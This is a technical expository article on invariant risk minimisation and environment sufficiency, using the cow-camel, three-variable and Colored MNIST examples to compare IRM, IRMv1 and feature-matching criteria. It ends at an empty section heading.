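# When invariant risk minimisation and sufficiency criteria recover the intended predictive features

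## Training environments, invariant features and what counts as recovering them

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a model on data from several sources and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The aim is a model that stays accurate when conditions change. Ordinary training does not protect against such changes, because any feature that helps predict the label lowers the training error, even if it helps only through an accident of data collection. Two criteria formalise the idea. Sufficiency requires that, once the features are known, the source of an example adds no information about its label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires that a single classifier on top of the features be optimal for every source. The two conditions often coincide, but some features satisfy only one of them. Whether either condition recovers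 the features the designer intended depends on assumptions about causes, data and training.

### Environments, risk and representations

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with pictures of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case, a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

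A model is a function f that maps an input X to a prediction of the label Y. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label, and the risk of f is its average loss. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, pools all the training examples and picks the f with the lowest average loss on the pool.

An environment, written e, is a data source or condition with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the variable E records which environment an example comes from. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures have a green background and another where 90% do. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, suggest Ireland and India, since many more Indian cows appear on city streets. The link between cow and background is strong in every case, but its strength varies, and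 that variation is evidence against relying on it. Pooling data from different environments discards this evidence. This happened with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled digits from different writers and conditions so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixtures of writers.

Rᵉ(f) denotes the risk of model f in environment e. The quantity of interest is the out-of-distribution risk, the largest Rᵉ(f) over all environments where f may be used, including those absent from training. Nobody can compute it from training data alone, so every method in this field needs an assumption about how unseen environments resemble those in training.

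Invariant learning usually splits the model into a representation Φ, which maps the input to features, and a head w, which maps the features to a prediction. In the cow problem, a good Φ would keep the animal's shape and discard the background, so the same w would work in both Ireland and India. Features are invariant over a given set of environments if their relation to the label is the same in each. Spurious features predict the label in training, but their relation to it changes between environments.

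### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which one can work everything out by hand. It has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a numerical label Y:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1.

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the loss is squared error.

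A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. When X₂ is added, both coefficients depend on the environment. Given X₁, Y has variance σ², and X₂ measures Y with error variance 1. The best estimate weights the two sources by their precision, which gives coefficients of 1/(σ²+1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ²+1) on X₂.

| Regression of Y on | Weight on X₁ (σ² = 10; 20) | Weight on X₂ (σ² = 10; 20) | Mean squared error (σ² = 10; 20) |
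|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1; 1 | none | 10; 20 |
| X₂ alone | none | 0.95; 0.98 | 0.95; 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09; 0.05 | 0.91; 0.95 | 0.91; 0.95 |

The last column is the source of the trouble. Using X₂ cuts the training error by a factor of more than ten, so no procedure that looks only at training error will give it up. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ the risk works out as

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

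Pooling the two environments in equal shares replaces σ² with its average, 15. The minimum is then at b = 15/16, or about 0.94, leaving a weight of only about 0.06 on X₁.

Minimising the worst training risk instead of the average makes the reliance on X₂ slightly worse. The bracket in the formula is never negative, so the environment with σ² = 20 always has the highest risk, and the best predictor for that environment puts a weight of 0.95 on X₂. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk, so that noisy environments do not dominate, does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the minimiser of any such worst-case objective is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Any weighting of these two environments behaves like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ stays between 0.91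 and 0.95.

Another remedy, common in work on adapting models to new domains, is to look for features with the same distribution in every environment. That would reject X₁ itself, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Keeping X₂ can make predictions worse when the environment changes. If σ² falls to 0.1, the pooled predictor has a squared error of about 0.88, while X₁ alone would give 0.1. If somebody intervenes and sets X₂ to one million, the pooled predictor is wrong by more than 900,000. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, and any noise variance for Y up to a fixed maximum. Over that set, the rule "predict X₁" is the only one of these linear predictors with finite out-of-distribution risk. This result requires that no permitted environment change how the average of Y depends on X₁.

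Invariance across the two training environments is not enough to identify that rule. The average of Y is 0 in both, so a model that ignores X₁ and X₂ and always predicts 0 is also invariant across them, though it is nearly useless. It would fail to be invariant only if another environment shifted the average of X₁, and with it the average of Y.

### How Colored MNIST is built

Colored MNIST applies the same causal pattern to images, and much of the later literature uses it as a benchmark. Arjovsky and colleagues give each grayscale MNIST digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, and flip this label with probability 25% to obtain the final label. They then colour the image red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit helps to determine the label and the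 label helps to determine the colour, just as X₁ leads to Y and Y to X₂.

A model that ignores colour can be at most 75% accurate in any of the three environments. Even if it reads every digit correctly, it recovers only the preliminary label, which is flipped at random in 25% of cases to give the final label. The flips don't depend on the digit's shape, so shape can't be used to predict them.

The label noise is essential to the design. Without it, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and ordinary training with enough data could reach zero error in every environment. The noise makes predictions from the digit wrong 25% of the time, while predictions from the colour are wrong only 10% or 20% of the time in the two training environments. When the two predictions disagree in training, the colour is more likely to be correct, so the most accurate classifier for either training environment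 uses colour alone. Its accuracy in the test environment is 10%.

### Invariant, causal and intended features

In both examples, the invariant feature is also the cause of the label and the feature the designer wants. In other cases, these may be different features.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that uses invariance to identify causes. It builds on an older idea in economics, that a causal mechanism stays the same when one intervenes elsewhere in the system. The method tests every subset of the input variables for invariance and returns only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If no environment interferes with the label's own mechanism and the test has level α, then with probability at least 1 − α the returned set contains only direct causes of the label, though it may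 be empty. IRM uses the same principle but does not require a list of meaningful variables, which the pixels of a photograph do not supply. IRM also places a weaker requirement on noise. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of the prediction errors to match across environments, and would therefore reject X₁ in the three-variable example, where the noise in Y changes.

A feature can pass the invariance test without being a cause. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that if the environments differ enough to reveal any missing cause or included effect, the sets of variables that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects. Adding a variable that is neither a direct cause nor an effect keeps such a set invariant, so the direct causes are only the smallest invariant set. Leaving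 out one of several causes can destroy invariance, so a causal feature can fail the test when it is tested alone.

When the training environments do not differ enough, effects of the target can also pass as invariant features. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses Steve Horvath's "epigenetic clock", which estimates a person's age from methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. Horvath trained it across many tissues, which plausibly favoured methylation sites that track age in all of them. Those sites are still effects of age, since age is elapsed time and no molecule causes it. The clock has also performed less well on some ethnic groups outside its training data, which shows that features are invariant only relative to particular environments.

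An invariant feature may not be the one the designer intended. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The task could be solved by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but it learned location. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the training data do not determine it. If they had collected the pictures in ten environments with the same layout in each, location would have been invariant across all ten.

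Intended features can also fail to be invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of predicting a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray. A radiologist would want the prediction to rest on the tumour's shadow, which is an effect of the tumour. If tumours are more common among one hospital's patients than another's, the same shadow is more likely to indicate a tumour at the first hospital, so its relation to the label differs between the two. For ordinary photographs, even the direction of causation is debatable. In the dialogue that closes their paper, one character repeats the view that a written digit is an effect of what the writer had in mind. The other replies that the label in a dataset is an annotation somebody produced by looking at the pixels.

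### Four meanings of "recovery"

Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, looks back on the method in *Against All Likelihood* and calls the problem "doubly underspecified", because training provides only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. He also describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited. A method can be meant to recover the intended features in at least four senses, and we need to know which one applies to understand why it disappoints.

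In one sense, a criterion recovers the intended features if only those features satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, and consider every environment with 25% label noise and a rate of agreement between colour and label strictly between 0% and 100%. Exactly two predictors are invariant across all these environments. One uses only the digit, and the other outputs zero for every image, so the criterion does not single out the digit even in this simple case.

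The criterion alone does not rule out the constant predictor, but the objective does because it also demands low risk. Recovery in this second sense means that the minimiser of the objective uses the intended features. That can fail even when every candidate is truly invariant, because the loss of an invariant predictor may still differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which IRM, by minimising the training loss, selects an invariant predictor with a higher out-of-distribution risk than another invariant predictor. Nearly minimising the objective does not guarantee recovery either. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, construct a model that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and the ERM solution everywhere else. Its invariance penalty is tiny, yet it can fail in environments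 far from the training ones. Recovery also depends on the form of the penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026) show in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that, in a simplified model, some penalties remove a spurious feature entirely at a finite strength, while others only shrink it.

Both of these senses assume that each environment's distribution is known exactly. With finite samples, a predictor that is exactly invariant in the population will usually appear to vary slightly, so a procedure needs a threshold for how much variation to tolerate. In Patel's experiments, two natural designs for an invariance test, both meant to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time, rejected it 49% and 100% of the time. The design Patel finally chose did better but still rejected too often.

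Finally, the training algorithm has to find the solution. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate number of samples (polynomial in the size of the problem), with as few as two environments. Any algorithm that did this in polynomial time would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be intractable. The result depends on that assumption and describes worst cases, so it does not show that telling cows from camels is hard. Experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) show a more ordinary difficulty: the features a network ends up using depend on how easily it can extract them from the input, as well as on how well they predict the label. For example, a colour is easier to extract than the shape of a digit.

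## When sufficiency and invariant risk minimisation are the same condition

Sufficiency is a condition on probabilities, and IRM is one on which head has the lowest risk. If the head can be any function and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the two conditions are equivalent for binary and multiclass labels, but not always for numerical labels. These results apply to exact distributions and the ideal form of IRM. IRMv1, the version people train in practice, imposes a weaker condition.

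### The two definitions

Let Z = Φ(X) stand for the features of an example. Environment sufficiency is the condition

Y ⊥ E | Z,

or in words, Y is independent of E given Z. Among examples with the same feature value z, the label must have the same distribution in every environment where z occurs. The share of the data that each environment supplies makes no difference, as long as each supplies some.

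Information theory turns the condition into a number. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) measures the average uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows Z. Learning the environment as well can only reduce this uncertainty, and the size of the reduction is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; E | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, E).

This difference equals zero exactly when environment sufficiency holds. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes a method for data without environment labels, which instead assigns labels that make the difference large for the features that vary.

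Fairness researchers study the condition with social groups as the environments. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call a score f(X) sufficient for a group attribute A if E[Y | f(X)] = E[Y | f(X), A]. Their labels are binary, so each side is the conditional probability that Y = 1. Their "sufficiency gap" is the average absolute difference between the two sides.

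IRM is a constrained optimisation problem. Writing w∘Φ for the model that applies Φ and then w, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argminᵥ Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

Under the constraint, replacing w with another head v cannot lower the risk in any single environment. The objective is to minimise total risk among the pairs that satisfy this constraint. In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) replace the constraint with environment sufficiency and note in a footnote that this differs from the original definition.

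### From the best head to the average label

Arjovsky and colleagues observe that, for common losses, the constraint is a condition on average labels, and Kamath and colleagues prove this. The average label among examples in environment e with feature value z is mₑ(z) = E[Y | Z = z, e].

1. The risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is an average over feature values of the expected loss at each one, E[ℓ(w(z), Y) | Z = z, e]. An unrestricted head can take any value at one z without affecting its value at another. It therefore minimises the risk in e exactly when it minimises the expected loss at every z that occurs there (strictly, at all but a set of probability zero).
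2. At a single z, let a be the prediction w(z) and m the average label mₑ(z). Under squared error the expected loss is (a − m)² plus the variance of Y given z. The variance does not depend on a, so the only minimum is at a = m. Under cross-entropy with a binary label, a is the predicted probability of a 1 and the expected loss is −m log a − (1 − m) log(1 − a). Its derivative is zero only at a = m.
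3. IRM requires one head to be optimal everywhere. If z occurs in both e and e′, then w(z) has to equal both mₑ(z) and mₑ′(z), so these two averages must be equal. If z occurs in only one environment, there is nothing to compare and the constraint has no force at z.
4. Conversely, suppose the averages agree wherever a feature value occurs in more than one environment. Setting w(z) to the shared average gives a head that is optimal in all of them.

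The constraint is thus equivalent to

E[Y | Φ(X) = z, e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = z, e′]

for every pair of environments and every z that occurs in both.

The proof still holds if the output is on a different scale. Many classifiers output log-odds, and the best log-odds are log(m/(1 − m)), which correspond one-to-one with m. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) gives the general form as m = σ(w(z)), where σ is a monotonic function that depends on the loss. However, if some z always occurs with label 1, the best log-odds are infinite, so no minimiser exists. Kamath and colleagues fix the definition by requiring that, for any ε > 0, a single head come within ε of the lowest possible risk in every environment.

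The argument needs an unrestricted head in step 1. A linear head can't change its prediction at one feature value without changing it at others, so the best linear head's prediction may differ from the average label for most values of z.

### Binary labels and classes

When the label is 0 or 1, its average mₑ(z) is the probability of a 1. The probability of a 0 is 1 − mₑ(z), so the average determines the whole distribution. Environments with equal averages therefore have equal label distributions, so IRM's constraint and environment sufficiency are the same condition.

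The same holds for several classes under one-hot coding, in which the label is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The average of these vectors is the list of class probabilities p, and both squared error on the vector and cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log aₖ, are lowest at a = p. But suppose we instead number three classes 1, 2 and 3 and train with squared error on the number. If z always occurs with class 2 in one environment, and with classes 1 and 3 half the time each in another, the average label at z is 2 in both. IRM's constraint would then hold at z even though the two label distributions have no class in common.

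Entropy also shows the equivalence. Under cross-entropy, the best head shared by all environments has a pooled risk of H(Y | Z), while separate heads for each environment could reach H(Y | Z, E). Sharing one head therefore raises the lowest achievable risk by the mutual information I(Y; E | Z), and IRM's constraint holds when this increase is zero. *ZIN* (2022) notes that results in terms of entropy carry over to other losses if one replaces each entropy with the lowest achievable risk. For squared error, the increase is the average of (E[Y | Z] − E[Y | Z, E])².

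One can compute these prices for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with equally common labels:

| Features in Z | Probability of the label they point to (first; second training environment) | Price of a shared head |
|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75%; 75% | 0 |
| Colour only | 80%; 90% | 0.014 bits |
| Both, when they agree | 92%; 96% | above 0 |
| Both, when they disagree (probability of the digit's label) | 43%; 25% | above 0 |

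Only the digit satisfies the two conditions, but colour comes close. Its violation is small compared with the 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the label that remain once the colour is known. A head that uses colour to predict 85% in both environments is off by only five percentage points in each.

Creager and colleagues note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) that group sufficiency, a fairness criterion, matches the constraint used in invariant learning when groups take the place of environments.

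### The loss decides what has to match

In the three-variable example, the average of Y given X₁ is the same in both training environments, but the noise around it has a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other. Under squared error, the head w(x₁) = x₁ is optimal in both, so X₁ satisfies IRM's constraint. It does not satisfy environment sufficiency, because the noise variance differs. No other choice of inputs satisfies sufficiency either. Using X₂, with or without X₁, makes the conditional average of Y differ between environments, and with no inputs the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other.

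Whether X₁ should pass depends on what the designer wants from the model. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately let the noise vary, reasoning that noise levels vary in real problems while the best prediction rule stays the same. This is reasonable for point predictions, but less satisfactory for someone who needs error bars. A 95% interval based on the average variance of 15 is X₁ ± 7.6, which would contain about 98% of the labels in the first environment and 91% in the second.

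*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) describes IRM as a relaxation of environment sufficiency that requires only the risk minimiser to match across environments. If the whole distribution of Y given z is the same in every environment, then for any given loss the best prediction is also the same, provided one exists. Sufficiency therefore implies IRM's constraint. Whether the converse holds depends on which property of the distribution minimises the expected loss.

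The median minimises expected absolute error. Suppose that at some z the label is always 1 in one environment, while in another it is 0 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4. Both means are 1, so the constraint holds at z under squared error, but the medians are 1 and 0, so it fails under absolute error. A head can also output a mean and a variance, with the negative Gaussian log-likelihood as the loss. The conditional mean and variance must then both match across environments, and X₁ fails in the three-variable example. If the head can output any distribution, the full conditional distribution maximises the expected log-likelihood, and IRM's constraint is the same as environment sufficiency even for numerical labels.

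Other losses impose a weaker condition than equal conditional averages. The 0–1 loss counts misclassifications, so only the most probable label has to match across environments. In Colored MNIST, predicting the label from colour is optimal under this loss in both training environments, so colour would pass IRM's test. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, call equality of conditional averages the minimal requirement behind invariant learning methods. That is correct for squared error and cross-entropy, but not for every loss.

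The choice between averages and full distributions also affects which cases the theorems cover. Toyota and Fukumizu prove that, under squared error, solving their version of IRM minimises the out-of-distribution risk. Among other conditions, the training environments must have the same invariances as the full set of environments, and together they must cover all values of the invariant features. The theorem also assumes that the full distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. It therefore does not cover the three-variable example, where the noise changes, although predicting X₁ is the right answer there too.

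### Constant and environment-revealing representations

A constant representation maps every input to the same value, so conditioning on it changes nothing and environment sufficiency reduces to Y ⊥ E. For a binary label, this means that the base rate, the share of examples with label 1, is the same in every environment. Colored MNIST has nearly equal base rates across environments, so a model that ignores the image passes. If one environment had a base rate of 50% and another 90%, the same model would fail.

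This case arises with Tang and Liu's CRIC, a score that measures how far a representation is from invariance, with 0 as the ideal. Under their definition, setting Φ(X) to 0 for every input gives a score of 0 only when the average label is the same in all environments, although they say it always does. They also remark that this representation is of little practical use.

An invariant representation can be useless without being constant. For the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, Kamath and colleagues work out the average label for all 15 non-empty subsets of the four possible inputs. The invariant representations are the constant, the digit, and one that records whether the digit and colour agree. This last one depends on the colour but carries no information about the label, which is 1 half the time whether or not they agree, so the best head on top of it is constant.

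Constant representations do little harm in IRM, because the objective also penalises high risk. Representations that reveal the environment are more dangerous, since they can have very low risk. If Z determines E, then H(Y | Z, E) equals H(Y | Z), so Y ⊥ E | Z is trivially true. No feature value then occurs in two environments, so step 3 of the derivation above never applies. This could happen with the pneumonia detector that picked up a hospital's metal token. If the token identifies the hospital, any representation that includes it satisfies both conditions, whatever else it contains.

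If the input reveals the environment, the representation that keeps everything, Φ(x) = x, satisfies the constraint, and no other representation can have a lower risk. IRM with unrestricted functions therefore returns the same predictor as ERM. This would happen in Colored MNIST if each training image had a small mark in the corner showing its environment. The best model would treat the colour as 80% or 90% reliable depending on the mark, and adjust slightly for the digit. It would satisfy sufficiency exactly in training. If the test images carried either mark, its predictions would still follow the colour and be right 10% of the time.

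Liu and colleagues prove that for any features Φ(X), however poor, the score E[Y | Φ(X), A] is sufficient. This score is the average label given the features and the group, so members of any group with score s have average label s. Once the score is known, knowing the group doesn't change the average label, which is what sufficiency requires. In the extreme case, which they call "pathological", the score gives everyone the average label of their group. A hospital model of this type would assign each patient the local pneumonia rate, using no information about the patient's lungs.

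They also show that ordinary training (ERM) tends towards sufficiency. For squared error, any score with risk L has a sufficiency gap of at most 4√(L − L*), where L* is the risk of the best score that uses both X and the group. When the group can be determined from X and the model class is rich enough, ERM can bring L close to L*, and the gap shrinks without any constraint. In experiments on census data and on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, ERM came fairly close to sufficiency, even for groups that the score did not take as an input.

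This is compatible with the premise of IRM, which is that ERM uses features that violate the condition, because L* is the risk of a predictor that knows the environment. In Colored MNIST without marks, a model cannot know the environment, so one that sees only the colour has to predict 85% where the best predictions given the environment would be 80% and 90%. Its excess squared error is 0.0025, so the theorem bounds the gap at 0.2, and the actual gap is 0.05. ERM violates sufficiency only slightly here, and the violation becomes serious only in the test environment.

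### Environment sufficiency and predictive sufficiency

In statistics, "sufficient" usually describes a summary that loses no relevant information. For a representation Φ(X), this is predictive sufficiency, the condition Y ⊥ X | Φ(X), which means that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once Φ(X) is known. Environment sufficiency concerns a different variable, E, and neither property implies the other.

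In Colored MNIST, the digit satisfies environment sufficiency but not predictive sufficiency, because the colour would add a good deal of information about the label. The digit and colour together satisfy predictive sufficiency, because they make up the whole two-bit input. They do not satisfy environment sufficiency, because the probability of the label given both differs between the two environments.

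Avoiding spurious features therefore means deliberately giving up predictive sufficiency in the training environments. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), Ahuja, Wang and colleagues treat invariance and sufficiency as separate assumptions. They assume that the average label given the invariant features is the same in all environments. They also assume that in at least one environment, which need not be a training environment, those features contain all the information that the input has about the label. In Colored MNIST, this would be an environment where the colour agrees with the label half the time and is therefore pure noise.

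Wording in the literature can obscure the difference between predictive sufficiency and environment sufficiency. Wang and Veitch describe "sufficiency invariance" as the representation being sufficient for predicting Y in each environment, which sounds like predictive sufficiency. However, their formula requires the distribution of Y given Φ(X) to be the same across environments, which is environment sufficiency.

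If the distribution of the inputs changes between environments but the distribution of Y given X stays fixed, the full input satisfies both properties. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that tasks with human annotations are often like this, because annotators apply the same standard to every picture. They offer this as a reason why ERM works as well as it does.

### Matching the features instead

Two other popular criteria compare the distribution of the features across environments. Marginal matching requires the features to have the same overall distribution in every environment, or Φ(X) ⊥ E. Class-conditional matching requires the features of examples with the same label to have the same distribution in every environment, or Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y.

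Marginal matching and environment sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. If Z has the same distribution in every environment, and Y has the same distribution given Z, then averaging over Z gives Y the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with marginal matching using base rates of 50% and 90%. A classifier built on matched features predicts label 1 equally often in both environments, so if it is perfect in the first, it predicts 1 half the time in the second. Its highest possible accuracy there is 60%, not the 20% they report, because all of its 1s could be right, but it labels the other half of the examples 0 and only a tenth of the examples have that label. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites the general bound that the error rates in the two groups add up to at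 least the difference between their base rates, which is 40 percentage points here.

Class-conditional matching allows base rates to differ, but it then conflicts with sufficiency for another reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds of label 1 given z are

odds in e = [P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0)] × base-rate odds in e.

Matching makes the ratio in brackets the same everywhere, so the odds given z change whenever the base rate does. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with a tumour and 20% of those without, at two hospitals. If half the patients at one hospital have tumours, a patient there with a shadow has an 80% chance of having a tumour. If 90% of patients at the other have tumours, the chance is 97%. The base rate has no effect only where the features predict the label perfectly, because the ratio is then zero or infinite. Parikh and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that every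 combination of group, score and label has positive probability.

When base rates are equal, class-conditional matching implies environment sufficiency and is stricter. Arjovsky and colleagues say class-conditional matching could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM, since the digits have the same distribution in all three environments. It would fail if one environment had more sevens than another, even though the probability of the label given the digit would be unchanged.

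| Condition | X₁ in the three-variable example | Constant representation, unequal base rates | Full input that reveals the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM's constraint, squared error | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Environment sufficiency | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Marginal matching | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Class-conditional matching | violated | satisfied | violated |

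Parikh and colleagues tested the conflict on real data, using a method that removed much of the group information from the features. On Adult, a census dataset about income, they measured the share of positive predictions that were correct in each group. If sufficiency held, we would expect these shares to be similar, although the choice of threshold can also create a gap. The difference between groups was 0.18 for ERM, 0.49 after marginal matching and 0.40 after class-conditional matching. On a Dutch dataset, class-conditional matching raised the difference only from 0.27 to 0.34, while marginal matching raised it to 0.63.

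Kamath and colleagues consider a stronger condition that combines marginal matching with environment sufficiency by requiring the joint distribution of Y and Φ(X) to be the same in every environment. This guarantees that a predictor's risk is also the same in every environment. IRM and sufficiency don't guarantee equal risk, because they allow some feature values to be more common in one environment than in another. Kamath and colleagues consider the joint condition too strict for many problems, since no representation can satisfy it when the base rates of Y differ between environments.

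Wang and Veitch instead reweight the examples. Giving an example with label y in environment e the weight P₀(y)/Pₑ(y), where P₀ is a reference distribution, makes the base rates equal across environments. Features whose distribution within each class is the same in every environment then satisfy IRM's constraint on the reweighted data. With a reference rate of 50%, the chance of a tumour given the shadow is 80% at both hospitals. The shadow therefore passes IRM's test after balancing, although it fails on the raw data. Wang and Veitch report that people who use IRM often balance the labels in this way without mentioning it.

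## How the practical penalty IRMv1 accepts predictors that violate sufficiency

IRM is a nested optimisation problem, because checking a single candidate Φ requires finding the best head for it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a simpler objective, IRMv1, which fixes the head and penalises the slope of each environment's risk. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), on text classification, describes IRMv1 as the version typically used. IRMv1's condition is a single equation per environment, while sufficiency needs one for every feature value. In a problem with only two binary inputs, this difference is enough to make IRMv1 rely on the spurious feature more than ERM does.

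### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues start by turning the constraint into a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e) ].

D measures how far w is from being the best head in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the objective is ERM.

Invariant Risk Minimization derives a usable D for linear heads and squared loss. The best head wᵉ then solves the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], obtained by setting the gradient of the risk with respect to w to zero. The squared distance between w and wᵉ is an obvious choice for D, but it behaves badly even in the three-variable example. Take the features X₁ and cX₂ and the head (1, 0), so that the prediction is X₁ whatever c is. The invariant representation has c = 0. For any other c, the best head puts a weight of σ²/((σ²+1)c) on the second feature. This weight has to offset the small scale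 of cX₂, so it grows without limit as c approaches 0.

The alternative is to measure how badly w violates the normal equations:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example this works out as c²σ⁴, a smooth function with its minimum in the right place. For σ² = 10 the two choices compare as follows:

| Scale c of the spurious feature | Squared distance between heads | Violation of the normal equations |
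|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser that reduces c step by step would see the distance penalty explode and then vanish only at exactly zero.

The penalty can still be driven to zero without changing the model's predictions. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction the same, but it multiplies the violation by γ and the penalty by γ². Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w. In principle this does not limit the model, since Φ can do whatever the head would have done. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) states this explicitly for a scalar head: if w and Φ solve IRM and w is not zero, then the head 1 and the representation wΦ solve it too.

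The fixed head could even be (1, 0, …, 0), in which case only the first feature affects the prediction. So Φ needs only one output, which is then the model's prediction. Call it φ(x). The normal-equation violation is, up to a constant, the gradient of the risk with respect to the head, and a gradient exists for other losses as well. This gives IRMv1:

minimise over φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ].

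The penalty is zero if no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in any environment. In that case, if the loss is convex, no large rescaling would lower it either. When training on small batches, Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared slope of the risk by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches, because the square of a single batch's slope is too large on average.

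### One equation per environment

With the loss ½(φ − Y)², the slope at w = 1 is E[(φ − Y)φ] in environment e. The penalty is therefore zero when

E[φ²] = E[φY] in every training environment.

To compare this with sufficiency, group the examples by their score. Let mₑ(s) be the average label in environment e among examples with φ = s. The condition becomes

E[φ · (φ − mₑ(φ))] = 0 in every training environment.

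With an unrestricted head, IRM's constraint would enforce sufficiency for binary labels by requiring s = mₑ(s) at every score s that occurs in e. IRMv1 only requires the errors s − mₑ(s), weighted by s, to average to zero, so predictions that are too high at one score can offset predictions that are too low at another.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* describes the same gap in terms of small changes to the head. An unrestricted head can change by any function h(φ), so optimality requires E[(φ − Y)h(φ)] = 0 for every h. With a scalar head, the condition only has to hold for h(φ) = φ, because the head can change only in proportion to φ. The paper calls this fragility the "fundamental design flaw of IRM" and proposes a different principle.

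The weighting by s also makes scores near zero contribute little to the penalty. A model that outputs 0 for every input always has zero penalty, because any multiple of 0 is 0. If the outputs are log-odds, this model gives every example a 50% chance of label 1, and its penalty is zero even in an environment where 90% of the labels are 1. Arjovsky and colleagues knew about this case and expected the risk term to rule it out. They left open whether some other predictor could violate invariance without being ruled out by either term.

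Kamath and colleagues show that, when φ can be any function, IRMv1 accepts every predictor that satisfies the ideal constraint, but also some that violate it. A predictor that satisfies the constraint has zero IRMv1 penalty because its head is already optimal in every environment, so rescaling its output cannot lower the risk in any of them. Giving Φ a hundred outputs and training a linear head on them would not change the set of accepted predictors. Any φ that passes alone also passes as one feature among a hundred, with the rest set to zero.

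When the representation is restricted, using a linear head can also make the penalty rule out features that satisfy sufficiency. *GRIT* (2025) notes that the best linear head may differ between environments even if the distribution of Y given the features is the same in both. Suppose Y = Z² in every environment. The best slope on Z is 1 if Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 2 if Z is 0 or 2. Z satisfies sufficiency, but no non-zero multiple of Z has zero penalty in both environments. The problem disappears if φ can compute Z².

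### The two-bit example in full

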